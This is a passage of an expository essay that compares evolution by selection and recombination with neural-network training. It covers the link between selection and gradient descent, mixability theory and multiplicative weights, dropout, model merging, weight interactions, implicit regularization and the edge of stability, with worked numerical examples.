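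Sourbut replied that selection in a varied environment could also produce correlated noise, and that engineers already use many methods that change step lengths. Sourbut admitted that the proof did not show that the noise had the same distribution, but considered this a minor detail. On this reading, the claim is that the models belong to the broad family of stochastic gradient methods.

That narrower claim is sound, and the critic's objections do not affect it. *Genes did misalignment first* goes too far in saying that the same inputs will lead to the same outputs. The proof shows only that selection on small mutations moves in the direction of the gradient on average.

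### Testing one change at a time

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, starts from a population genetics model developed by John Gillespie and Allen Orr. The model describes a haploid population in which selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. At almost any time, all the individuals are genetically the same, so recombination would have nothing to reshuffle even if the population were sexual.

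In their version for neural networks, the program tests a number of random changes to the current weights separately and keeps the best. They proved that this approaches a gradient step as the number of changes goes to infinity, if the changes are small, the loss surface is smooth and the gradient is not zero. This is because, among all changes of the same small length, the one in the direction of a gradient step lowers the loss most.

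This limit is hard to approach in all but small networks. Their formula implies that with 100 weights, fewer than one random direction in 10^30 lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. Still, a network with 9,854 weights learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy after 800 steps, trying only 20 changes per step. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but networks of this kind usually do far better when trained with backpropagation.

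The theorem cannot explain this result, because 20 changes are too few to find the gradient. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that many different changes would improve a large network, and that a random change only has to be one of them. As evidence, they measured the angles between gradients computed from different small batches at the same weights. With four examples in each batch, the most common angle was about 80 degrees, so the gradients from different batches pointed in almost unrelated directions.

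They also argue that combining several changes is unnecessary and probably harmful. If they are right, this would count against both recombination and the averaging in evolution strategies. They found that helpful changes were nearly at right angles to one another, as unrelated random changes are, and concluded that a mixture of two might not be helpful.

But changes at right angles need not interfere. In the two-weight model, the starting loss is 0.25. Raising u by 0.1 lowers it to 0.16, and raising v by 0.1 lowers it to about 0.20. Making both changes, which are at right angles, lowers the loss to about 0.12. Two small changes interfere only if their interaction, δᵀHη, is large, and the experiment did not measure this. The language models in the second section also improved when evolution strategies averaged 30 noise vectors.

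### Grimmer's lineages

The results so far produce simple gradient descent from one parent at a time. Grimmer begins instead with a very large asexual population and follows only part of it. He assumes that genomes are lists of continuous values, that mutations are normally distributed with variance μ² in every direction, and that an individual's fitness does not depend on how common other genotypes are.

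Because there is no recombination, we can divide the population into groups in any way we like, let each evolve separately and then add them back together, giving more weight to those that had more offspring. The result is exactly the same as if we had followed the whole population. Grimmer uses groups whose genomes are normally distributed. If a group's covariance matrix V is small enough that the logarithm of fitness F is nearly quadratic across the group, and V is small compared with the inverse of the curvature, one generation of selection moves its mean by approximately

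V∇log F

As in Frank's law, the variance acts as the learning rate. Mutation then adds μ² to the variance in every direction. To stop the group from growing too wide for the approximation, Grimmer divides it into smaller groups and follows one chosen at random. The smaller group's mean will usually differ from that of the original, which adds noise. If V′ is the variance to be carried into the next generation, the covariance of the noise has to be

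W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

where I is the identity matrix. With a constant learning rate, the noise variance in each weight is μ² per generation. If μ² is 0.0001 and the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.009, the noise variance for that generation rises to 0.0011. A learning rate also cannot rise by more than μ² in a generation, so going from 0 to 0.01 takes at least 100 generations.

Under these conditions, gradient descent with the right noise simulates one lineage in an asexual population. Grimmer's groups are only a method of calculation, so the noise comes from choosing which group to follow, and the population as a whole changes without randomness. His model is therefore the closest formal match to the view that a training run resembles asexual inheritance.

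It also shows that ordinary gradient descent leaves out the correlations that selection creates between weights. Suppose two weights have equal variances of 0.1 and no correlation, and log fitness includes an interaction of +1 between them, so raising one increases the benefit of raising the other. By the third section's rule for how selection changes a covariance matrix, after one round and before mutation, both variances are still about 0.1, but the weights have a correlation of 0.1. The correlation arises because individuals with high values of both weights, or low values of both, left more offspring.

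In the next generation, selection on one weight would also move the other. The association between A and B in the clonal population built up in the same way. Plain gradient descent has no such covariance. In Grimmer's model, this means following a new group each time, one in which the weights are uncorrelated. The whole population keeps its correlations, but the lineage we follow does not, and in this one respect it resembles a population that recombination has reshuffled.

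### Steps of finite size

All these derivations rely on changes small enough for the gradient to predict their effects. They show that selection can follow the gradient without recombination or averaging over partners, and that interactions have a negligible effect on which small changes survive a single step.

But interactions can still determine the outcome over many steps. In the network with weights x and y, the slope for x is −0.05 when y is 0.5 and +0.04 when y is 0.6, so x will eventually reverse direction if y rises far enough, however small the steps are. Taking the limit of small steps removes interactions between simultaneous changes, but the gradient at each new point still includes the effects of all earlier changes.

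Real training also uses steps that are not infinitesimal. Kucharavy and colleagues acknowledge that large learning rates matter for how well networks perform on new examples, which the small-step limit cannot explain. Grimmer's conditions can also be hard to meet. On a standard test problem, a narrow curved ridge, plain gradient steps required a variance of only about 0.000003 because the sides were steep, while μ² was 0.0001. Selection had so little effect that the lineage mostly wandered at random. Allowing more variance along the ridge than across it solved this, but the method was no longer plain gradient descent.

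With larger mutations, selection can find improvements that gradient descent misses. Suppose x and y are both zero, the equivalent of A′b, where performance is 1.1. Both slopes are negative, so gradient descent stays there. A mutation that changes x to 0.3 and y to 1 raises performance to 1.12, even though either change alone would lower it. Selection would favour this mutant because it acts on the whole combination, and an asexual lineage would then pass that combination on intact.

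## The case that averaging favours parts that work with many partners

A group of biologists and computer scientists argues that breaking up combinations of genes, even good ones, is what sex contributes to evolution. On their account, an allele has to do well with many partner genes to spread, so averaging over partners is itself a selection pressure. Biologists have usually treated the breakup of good combinations as a disadvantage that some other benefit of sex must outweigh.

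### Mixability

The idea grew out of a puzzle in computer science. Simulated annealing is a search method that randomly changes one candidate solution and usually keeps the improvements. Genetic algorithms recombine solutions from a population. According to the Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010), simulated annealing tends to work well and genetic algorithms do not, yet nearly all species recombine their genes. The biologist Adi Livnat and the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou concluded that sex must be good at something other than finding the fittest combination.

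Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, proposed that selection with sex favours mixability, an allele's ability to perform well across different combinations. In its simplest form, an allele's mixability is the mean fitness of all possible genotypes that carry it, each counted equally. In computer simulations using the standard equations of population genetics, they found that selection with sex reliably raised this quantity.

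The Simons Foundation gives an example with three alleles at each of two loci in a haploid organism. The table shows the fitness of each genotype.

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A₂ | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| A₃ | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.67 |

Without sex, the clones A₁B₁ and A₂B₂ take over, each with a fitness of 7. With sex, recombination keeps pairing A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, and both combinations have low fitness. A₃ does moderately well with every partner, so A₃ and B₃ prevail, and the population ends up with a fitness of 6.

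That result depends on the starting frequencies. If every allele starts at one third and recombination reshuffles the alleles completely, A₃B₃ takes over. If instead A₁ and B₁ start at about 38%, A₂ and B₂ at about 28%, and A₃ and B₃ at one third, A₃ leads for a few generations, but A₁ and B₁ make each other fitter and A₁B₁ takes over despite the reshuffling. A smaller starting difference, such as 35% against 32%, does not change the winner.

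Livnat and colleagues say the effect occurs during the evolutionary transient, their term for the long period between the first few generations and the final equilibrium. They think this period matters most because the environment will usually change before a population reaches equilibrium. They also found that sexual populations did worse than asexual ones at raising average fitness. Livnat, Papadimitriou and Feldman later derived the difference algebraically for a simple case in *An analytical contrast between fitness maximization and selection for mixability*.

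The term "mixability" is used for two quantities, and the argument depends on which one we mean. One is the equal-weighted mean in the table, and the other weights each partner by its frequency in the current population, so it equals the mean fitness of the allele's carriers when there is no linkage disequilibrium. Selection acts on the second, which is already part of Fisher's account. In the last section's AB example, A has a lower equal-weighted mean than A′ but still spreads when B is common enough.

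Vasylenko, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Sex*, give a more extreme case in a diploid population, where allele j is very common, allele i is very rare, and individuals with one copy of each are far fitter than all others. Allele i can then jump from near zero to near 50% in one generation, even if j has the higher mixability. They regard such cases as artificial and exclude them by starting all alleles at equal frequencies. The equal-weighted mean is therefore a good guide to selection only when the population contains a fairly even mixture of partners.

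### Sampling combinations that do not exist yet

No population can contain every combination of its alleles. Two alleles at each of 16 loci give 65,536 haploid genotypes, and real organisms have thousands of loci. Livnat's group argues that sex lets a small population act as a random sample of this space, much as a survey of a few thousand people can represent a country. An allele that does well in the sample will probably also do well in combinations that have not yet occurred.

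Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, tested this by simulating one generation in populations of 2,000. They drew fitnesses at random, then rescaled them so that one allele at a locus had a slightly higher mean fitness across all genotypes than the other. With 16 loci and a difference of about 1%, the better allele gained on the other in 58% of trials, although only 4.3% of the possible genotypes had appeared in the population. With larger differences, it nearly always gained.

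To compare sex with asexual reproduction, they began with two clones that differed at all 12 loci.

| Advantage in mixability | Better allele gains, asexual | Better allele gains, free recombination |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 52% | 60% |
| 4.7% | 56% | 82% |
| 11.1% | 64% | 99% |

The asexual population is at a severe disadvantage here because its result depends on the fitness of just two genotypes. An asexual population that started with thousands of genotypes would do much better for one generation. Vasylenko and colleagues chose two clones because a well-mixed asexual population would behave like a sexual one at first and hide the effect of recombination. The simulation therefore shows that reshuffling creates a good sample of genotypes where there was none. It does not test the difference between the two kinds of mixability, because all the alleles start at equal frequencies.

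The 2019 paper adds that the argument requires interactions between genes to be common but to follow some pattern. If an allele had the same effect in every background, there would be nothing to learn from sampling backgrounds. If fitness were a completely random function of the genotype, an allele's success in some combinations would reveal nothing about its success in others. The simulation builds in a simple pattern by giving one allele a higher mean.

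Livnat acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain how sex survives in the short term, when an asexual competitor would reproduce more efficiently. Sean Rice, an evolutionary biologist at Texas Tech University, told the Simons Foundation that sex probably also helps by producing new combinations faster than mutation can, and that this benefit would be hard to separate from the one Livnat proposes.

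### Selection as a learning algorithm

The group then linked mixability to the multiplicative weights update algorithm from machine learning. The algorithm keeps a weight for each option and, after every round, multiplies it by a factor that grows with how well the option did. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) explains it with football betting. A gambler gives more influence to the experts whose past predictions were better. Over many games, the gambler does almost as well as the best expert, without knowing at the start who that is.

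Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, showed that allele frequencies can change by the same rule. They assume weak selection, meaning that all genotypes have nearly equal fitness. The fitness of the genotype AᵢBⱼ is 1 + sΔᵢⱼ, where s is small and Δᵢⱼ lies between −1 and 1. Let xᵢ be the frequency of Aᵢ and yⱼ the frequency of Bⱼ. If there is no linkage disequilibrium, a fraction yⱼ of Aᵢ's carriers have Bⱼ, so their mean fitness is 1 + smᵢ, where

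mᵢ = Σⱼ yⱼΔᵢⱼ

Selection multiplies the allele's frequency by its carriers' mean fitness and divides by the mean fitness of the population. The new frequency is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(1 + smᵢ)/(1 + sm̄)

where m̄ is the average of mᵢ over the alleles at that locus. This is the multiplicative weights rule with a learning rate of s, and mᵢ is the frequency-weighted kind of mixability.

The first section's two-locus example fits the formula with s = 0.2. Δ is 1 for Ab, −1 for AB, and 0 for the other two genotypes. When B is at 25%, m is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for A and 0 for a. The rule then gives A the same new frequency as the first section's calculation.

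In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) describe the process as a coordination game, in which all players receive the same payoff. Each locus is a player, its alleles are the available moves, and the frequency of an allele is the probability of playing that move. The shared payoff is the organism's fitness. The paper brought the result to a wider audience of biologists.

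The derivation also assumes an infinite haploid population with random mating, no mutation and non-overlapping generations, in which each offspring inherits each allele independently from one parent or the other. The researchers justify ignoring linkage disequilibrium with a theorem by Thomas Nagylaki. Under weak selection, recombination reduces linkage disequilibrium to roughly the size of s within about 3 log(1/s) generations, or about 14 generations when s is 0.01. After that, a process without linkage disequilibrium stays close to the real one.

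### Objections to the learning account

The population geneticist Nick Barton and two colleagues, Novak and Paixão, wrote a commentary on the 2014 paper, *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*. They accepted the equivalence but said that whether it explains the success of natural selection or of the algorithm depends on one's perspective. IST Austria's summary compares this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with Newton's laws or with the principle of least action and get the same motion either way.

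The commentary also pointed out that asexual populations follow the multiplicative weights rule, with whole genotypes as the options, which weakens the link to sex. Almost any selection has this form. *Making the most of potential* shows that if the learning rate goes to infinity, the rule becomes the standard equation in which each type's frequency is multiplied by its relative fitness. *Sex as an Algorithm*, a review by Livnat and Papadimitriou, replies that sex is special because each gene runs the algorithm separately, in a context that the other genes create. This difference is real, but it comes from recombination rather than from the algorithm.

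Meir and Parkes (2015) showed in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* that assuming no linkage disequilibrium is inconsistent with the equations, because selection creates it. In the 50:50 population of the first section, one generation of selection leaves AB at 20%, whereas multiplying the frequencies of A (50%) and B (45%) gives 22.5%. Ordinary recombination only halves this difference.

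Meir and Parkes corrected the result by letting the players' moves be correlated, so that each allele's payoff reflects the partners it actually occurs with. The correspondence then holds exactly for any number of loci and any fitnesses, recombination rate and starting frequencies, without assuming weak selection. But they concluded that the correspondence implies nothing about the population beyond what follows from its converging to an equilibrium.

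Their conclusion bears on a claim about diversity. Let Mᵢ be the sum of allele i's values of m over all past generations. If the alleles at a locus start equally common, the rule produces nearly the frequencies that maximise

Σ xᵢMᵢ − (1/s) Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

The second part is 1/s, a large number, times the entropy of the allele frequencies, which is largest when all alleles are equally common. Livnat and Papadimitriou take this as a sign that selection under sex is sensitive to diversity. However, the same formula describes an asexual population if we replace alleles with genotypes. The entropy part also matters less over time. With s = 0.01 its multiplier is 100, while two alleles whose values of m differ by 0.1 will differ in M by 100 after 1,000 generations.

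Chastain and colleagues also proved that many equilibria keep several alleles at each locus. With ten alleles at each of two loci and random fitnesses, their formula gives an expected 78 or more equilibria with two alleles at each locus. But haploid populations do not stay at these equilibria. In the AB example, there is one where A is exactly at the frequency above which B spreads, and B is exactly at the frequency above which A spreads. Any small departure from it can send the population towards AB or A′b. Barton (2016) writes in his lecture notes that haploid populations with constant fitnesses always end with one allele at each locus.

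Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*, reached the same conclusion with a model of continuous change. Without mutation, a sexual population's mean fitness rises steadily until only one genotype remains, and no single allele change would improve that genotype. Which genotype remains depends on the starting point, whereas an asexual population that contains every genotype always reaches the fittest one. This explains why A₃B₃ won from one starting point in the table and A₁B₁ from another. Sex favours alleles that work well with their most common partners, and the number of different partners can shrink as selection proceeds.

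### Dropout

If selection for mixability works, a training method that keeps changing a weight's partners should have a similar effect. Dropout is one such method. At each training step, it switches off a new random set of the network's units, the small processing elements that the weights connect, and runs backpropagation on the rest. Engineers usually scale up the outputs of the remaining units to make up for the missing ones, and they use the whole network after training.

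Let r be the list of which units are on, and L(θ, r) the loss of the resulting sub-network with weights θ. Each step gives the gradient for one value of r. Because the probabilities of r do not depend on the weights, the expected gradient is

E[∇L(θ, r)] = ∇E[L(θ, r)]

On average, dropout follows the gradient of the mean loss across all the sub-networks. A layer of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and a single step samples only one per example, just as an allele's success in one generation depends on the genotypes that happen to exist. Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient with every unit present.

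Suppose a network has two units that contribute u and v to the output, and the target is 1. Without dropout, the loss is (u + v − 1)², which is zero at u = 3 and v = −2. Each unit makes a large error that the other cancels, but the slope of the loss is zero for both, so training leaves them unchanged.

Now switch each unit off with probability one half and double the contribution of any that remains.

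| Units on | Output | Loss | Slope for u | Slope for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only u | 6 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Only v | −4 | 25 | 0 | −20 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 13 | 6 | −4 |

The average slopes lower u and raise v, so dropout breaks up the pair. The averaged loss is lowest when u and v are both ⅓. Either unit is then useful without the other, but the full network gives ⅔ instead of 1. Like the sexual population in the first table, the network does worse in the best case but better across many combinations.

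The averaged loss in this example equals (u + v − 1)² + u² + v². The extra terms, u² + v², penalise large weights, and engineers often add such a penalty to the loss directly, without dropout. The benefit of dropout might therefore come partly from smaller weights rather than from changing partners. Evolution strategies would leave the slopes here unchanged because the loss is quadratic, but dropout changes them because its noise is proportional to the contribution it switches off.

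Dropout also differs from recombination in that it removes a unit's partners and later restores the same ones, whereas recombination gives an allele a different partner. Dropout therefore tests whether a unit can work without particular partners, but not whether it would work with unfamiliar ones.

### What dropout was meant to do, and what it does

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had mixability in mind when they invented dropout. Vasylenko and colleagues report that Hinton's group viewed mixability as nature's way of simplifying interactions between genes, and designed dropout to prevent units from working only with specific other units. Hinton's group called this dependence co-adaptation.

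In 2012, Hinton's group tested dropout on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits. The best published result for an ordinary network of the same general kind was 160 errors. Switching off half of the internal units during training reduced this to about 130, and also hiding a random 20% of the pixels reduced it to about 110. These results do not show why accuracy improved.

In a longer 2014 paper, Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues looked for co-adaptation more directly. They trained two networks, one with dropout and one without, to reproduce images of digits. Each had 256 internal units. Few units in the network trained without dropout detected anything recognisable on their own, while many in the other responded to strokes, edges or spots. A unit's typical average activity was also lower with dropout, at about 0.7 compared with about 2.0. The networks reproduced the images about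 equally well. This supports the claim that dropout makes units more useful individually, but the researchers did not measure how badly each unit failed with unfamiliar partners.

Later work offers another explanation for some of dropout's benefit. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), Zhuang Liu and colleagues showed that using dropout only at the start of training could help image models too small to fit their training data. During that early phase, gradients from different minibatches pointed in more similar directions and closer to the gradient for the whole dataset. The models also reached a lower final training loss, and it is not obvious how preventing over-reliance on particular partners would explain that.

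Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining, usually because the models see most of their text only once and so have little opportunity to memorise it. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Houjun Liu, John Bauer and Christopher Manning trained two types of language model with one pass through the data, and both did better on later language tasks without dropout. Using dropout only at the start also gave worse results than leaving it out, unlike in the image models. Their models were small by current standards. Still, training capable models evidently does not require a pressure to work with changing partners, and engineers have found dropout most useful when data is scarce.

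### Merging networks

Engineers can also recombine networks after training through model merging, which makes one network from two or more by averaging their weights or taking some layers from each. Merging resembles sexual reproduction more closely than dropout does, because it can put weights from different networks together.

Merging works best on networks that were recently trained from the same starting network. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed this in *Model soups* (2022) by fine-tuning many copies of one pretrained image model with different settings and averaging their parameters. The average was often more accurate than the best single copy. In one version they added a copy only if it improved the average's accuracy on held-out images, which selected for copies that worked well with those already included.

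The two-weight model from the first section shows how merging can fail. Its output is uvx, so when the input and target are both 1, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of zero. Their average is (0, 0), which outputs 0 and has a loss of 1. Taking u from one setting and v from the other gives an output of −1 and a loss of 4. But the average of (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.91) has a loss of almost zero.

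Large networks can differ in a similar way because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units together with all their connections does not change the network's output. Two networks trained from different random starting weights may therefore do the same job with different units, and averaging the networks then mixes unrelated weights. Recombination in organisms avoids this problem because the two chromosomes line up, so an allele nearly always replaces another allele of the same gene.

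In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match those of another before averaging the two. For some wide image classifiers, this let them average two separately trained networks with almost no increase in loss. The method worked less well on narrower networks, so differences in unit order are not the only source of incompatibility.

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that a short period of shared training can be enough for networks to work well when averaged. They copied a network and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. If they made the copies before any training, the average of the finished networks usually performed poorly on the larger tasks. If they trained the network briefly before copying it, the average worked about as well as either copy.

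Merging models once at the end of training cannot favour mixable weights, because the weights have already formed with fixed partners. Federated learning merges during training. Several computers train copies of a model separately and average them at regular intervals, so each copy's changes last only to the extent that they still work when combined with the others' changes. This is closer to the pressure that recombination puts on an allele.

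## Interactions between weights that change the course of training

Every step of ordinary training changes all the weights at once, so the slopes calculated before the step are soon out of date. Interactions between weights therefore matter even though ordinary training, unlike federated learning, never mixes the weights of different networks. In a model with two weights, we can calculate exactly how much they matter, and experiments on larger networks show that they affect which solution training reaches.

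### Moving two weights at once

The approximation behind Newton's method also shows what interactions add to a training step. If the step is δ, the gradient g and the Hessian H, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

The gradient assigns credit only through the first term. In the second term, the diagonal entries of H correct for curvature along each weight separately, and the off-diagonal entries add the part of the change that appears only when two weights move together. Geneticists measure epistasis between two mutations in the same way, by comparing the double mutant's effect with the sum of the two single mutants' effects. For small changes, the off-diagonal entries of H therefore measure pairwise epistasis between weights.

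The gradient also changes during the step, by about Hδ. This corresponds to the changing average effects in Fisher's two-term split of the change in mean fitness.

We can test both approximations on the two-weight model from the first section. With an input and target of 1, and the loss halved to simplify the slopes, it becomes

L = ½(1 − xy)²

The slope of the loss is −y(1 − xy) with respect to x and −x(1 − xy) with respect to y. At x = y = 0.5, the loss is 0.2813 and both slopes are −0.375, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises each weight to 0.6875.

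| Weights moved | Loss afterwards | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 0.2153 | 0.0659 |
| y only | 0.2153 | 0.0659 |
| Both | 0.1390 | 0.1422 |

The falls in loss from moving each weight alone add up to 0.1318, so about 7% of the actual fall of 0.1422 occurs only because both weights moved. The slopes alone predict a fall of 0.1406, which happens to be closer to the actual fall than the 0.1494 we get by including the Hessian. The Hessian entry for the pair, 2xy − 1, is −0.5 here and adds 0.0176 to the predicted fall, but higher-order interactions reduce the fall by 0.0072.

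The prediction for the gradient fails more badly at this step size. With a learning rate of 0.05, Hδ predicts that each slope will change by −0.0047, and the actual change is −0.0042. With a learning rate of 0.5, it predicts −0.047, but the actual change is +0.012.

An interaction can also make two changes harmful together when each would help alone. Suppose both weights are 1.1 and the learning rate is 1.5. The loss is 0.022, and the step lowers each weight to about 0.75. Moving either weight alone reduces the loss to 0.015, but moving both raises it to 0.093, because both changes correct the same error and together they overshoot. The Hessian entry for the pair is negative when xy is below ½, so the two changes reinforce each other, and positive when xy is above ½, so each change reduces the benefit of the other.

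### The same weight beside opposite partners

Suppose we now start x at 0.1 and y at either 0.2 or −0.2, and train with small steps.

| Start (x, y) | First slope for x | First slope for y | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | −0.196 | −0.098 | (0.99, 1.01) |
| (0.1, −0.2) | +0.204 | −0.102 | (−0.99, −1.01) |
| Average | +0.004 | −0.100 | |

The average slope for x is almost zero, much like the average effect of allele A when allele B is at 50%. Both runs still learn the task, because each computes the slope for x using the value of x's partner weight in that run. One run raises x by about 0.9 and the other lowers it by about 1.1.

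The average slope for y is nonzero only because x is 0.1 in both starts. If x also starts at −0.1 half the time, the slopes for both weights average to exactly zero over the four possible starts, yet all four runs still reach a loss near zero. A method that averaged over the four starts before every step would have no direction to follow. Gradient descent has this problem only if both weights start at exactly zero.

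So averaging over starting points can erase a signal that is strong in every run. The slope at the start of a run isn't a reliable guide to the rest of the run either. In the second run, the slope for y is −0.102, so gradient descent raises y from −0.2 to about −0.17. By then x has fallen to zero. As x becomes negative, the slope for y changes sign, and y falls to −1.01. Crediting y according to its first slope would therefore get the direction of its overall change wrong.

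### Products of many weights

A deep network multiplies the effects of many layers, so more than two weights can interact. Each part of the gradient is calculated as if the other layers will stay fixed, but training updates all the layers simultaneously. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, warns about this in its chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models*. Its example is a network with one unit per layer and no other processing, whose output is the input times the product of its weights.

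Suppose the input and every weight are 1, so the output is also 1, and a step raises every weight by 0.1. Any one of these changes alone would raise the output by 0.1.

| Layers | Sum of the separate changes | Added by pairs | Added by triples | Added by larger groups | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 5 | 12.3 | 19.6 | 79.5 | 116.4 |

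With 10 layers, the slopes account for most of the change, and the Hessian accounts for nearly all the rest. With 50 layers, the slopes and the Hessian together account for only 15% of it. Newton's method would not solve this problem, because it ignores interactions among three or more weights. One remedy is batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and spread, so that changes in earlier layers disturb later ones less.

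Real networks are not pure products, and engineers use steps far smaller than 10% of each weight. The example shows how quickly interactions can accumulate with depth, but not how large they are in a working model.

### The penalty hidden in a finite step

If steps were infinitely small, the slopes would adjust continuously as the weights moved, and the weights would follow a smooth path called gradient flow. A real step uses the slopes from its starting point for its whole length, so it misses any turn the flow would have made.

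We can calculate the difference. If the learning rate is η, one step covers the same stretch of training as gradient flow over a time η. During that time the slopes change by about −ηHg in total, and by half that on average, so the flow moves the weights by

−ηg + ½η²Hg

Gradient descent moves them by −ηg, which differs from the flow by −½η²Hg. Since the gradient of |g|² is 2Hg, the same difference would arise if we followed gradient flow on a slightly different loss:

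L + (η/4)|g|²

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this extra term in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. It penalises steep places on the loss surface, and it arises because the slopes interact with the step, not because anyone adds it to the loss. Including it reduces the error of the flow over one step from the order of η² to the order of η³.

The penalty appears only when we compare gradient descent with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a full-batch step is exactly −ηg, so comparing it with −ηg leaves nothing to explain. The gradient gives each weight's movement exactly in every step, and interactions between weights affect where the steps lead.

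In the two-weight model, |g|² is 2(x² + y²)L, so for a given loss the penalty is larger when the weights are larger. Every point where xy = 1 has zero loss, and the penalty affects which of these points training reaches. Gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, while a gradient descent step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − xy)².

If training starts at (3, 2) with a learning rate of 0.1, the slopes are 10 and 15, and a single step lands exactly on a solution, (2, 0.5). Gradient flow from the same start ends at about (2.28, 0.44). The sum x² + y² is 4.25 at the first solution and 5.39 at the second. In Barrett and Dherin's simulations of this kind of model, larger learning rates also led to solutions with smaller weights.

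They also trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared networks that fitted the training data perfectly, each at its point of highest accuracy on new images. Those trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher accuracy, and were less affected by random changes to their weights. These comparisons are correlations, because the learning rate also affects training in other ways. In a more direct test, which they described as an initial demonstration, they added the penalty explicitly to the loss for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and its accuracy on new photographs rose by more than 12%.

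Barrett and Dherin also predict stronger regularisation in larger networks. This partly follows from their notation, since they write the penalty as the mean squared slope times a coefficient proportional to the number of weights. The penalty equals η/4 times the sum of the squared slopes, so it is stronger in a larger network only if that sum is larger.

### The version for minibatches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to minibatches. Suppose one pass through the data, called an epoch, consists of m minibatches, and let gⱼ and Hⱼ be the gradient and Hessian of batch j at the start of the pass. By the time training reaches batch j, the earlier batches have moved the weights, which changes its gradient. The total movement is about

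−η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼgₖ

where k runs over the batches before j. If we average over every possible order of the batches, each pair occurs equally often in either order, so the second term becomes ½η² times the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs of different batches. Gradient flow over the same stretch of training has the same sum but also includes the terms in which j and k are the same batch. Leaving out those terms has the same effect as adding this penalty to the loss:

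(η/4m) Σⱼ |gⱼ|² = (η/4)|g|² + (η/4m) Σⱼ |gⱼ − g|²

The first term on the right is Barrett and Dherin's penalty. The second grows when gradients from different batches point in different directions.

This qualifies the earlier example of two sets of training examples with the same mean slope, one where every slope is −0.5 and one with an equal mixture of −3 and +2. The mean squared slope is 0.25 in the first set and 6.5 in the second, so if we train on one example at a time, the penalty is 26 times as large in the second. Over many steps, even plain gradient descent moves away from weight settings where the examples disagree, although this effect is much weaker than following the mean.

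Smith and colleagues tested the formula by training an image classifier for 6,400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the ordinary loss, accuracy on new images was highest at a learning rate of 1/64, which was 16 times the best rate for accuracy on the training images. They then trained at a rate of 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss, replacing η in the penalty with an adjustable strength. The best strength was also 1/64. With the penalty at that strength, the same learning rate was best for both sets of images.

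They also took several small steps on each minibatch before moving to the next, which keeps the randomness of minibatches but weakens the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with sixteen. If randomness alone explained the benefit of large learning rates, sixteen steps should have done about as well as one.

The derivation is less secure than these results. It describes only the average run over all batch orders, and it assumes that mη is small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with 32 images per batch and a learning rate of 1/64, mη is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme and say that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) did the corresponding analysis for Adam, which Barrett and Dherin had left open.

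### Training at the edge of stability

This kind of analysis also fails when the learning rate is large enough to make the weights oscillate. That threshold depends on the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian).

For a loss of ½Sx², where S is the sharpness, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x jumps across the minimum and lands further from it each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on the sharpness is 200.

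Interactions can make the sharpness far greater than the curvature along any single weight. In the two-weight model at (1, 1), the curvature is 1 if we move either weight alone but 2 if we move both together. This is why a learning rate of 1.5 worked for one weight and failed for two. For a product of 50 weights that are all 1, the learning rate can be as high as 2 if we move only one weight, but only 0.04 if we move them all together.

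Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that successful training does not stay within this limit, contrary to what standard theory had led researchers to expect. They trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, to exclude minibatch noise, and measured the sharpness during training. It usually rose until it reached 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate, and in one run with a learning rate of 0.01 the loss jumped about 215 steps later. But the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss kept falling over long periods while going up and down over short ones. They called this the edge of stability.

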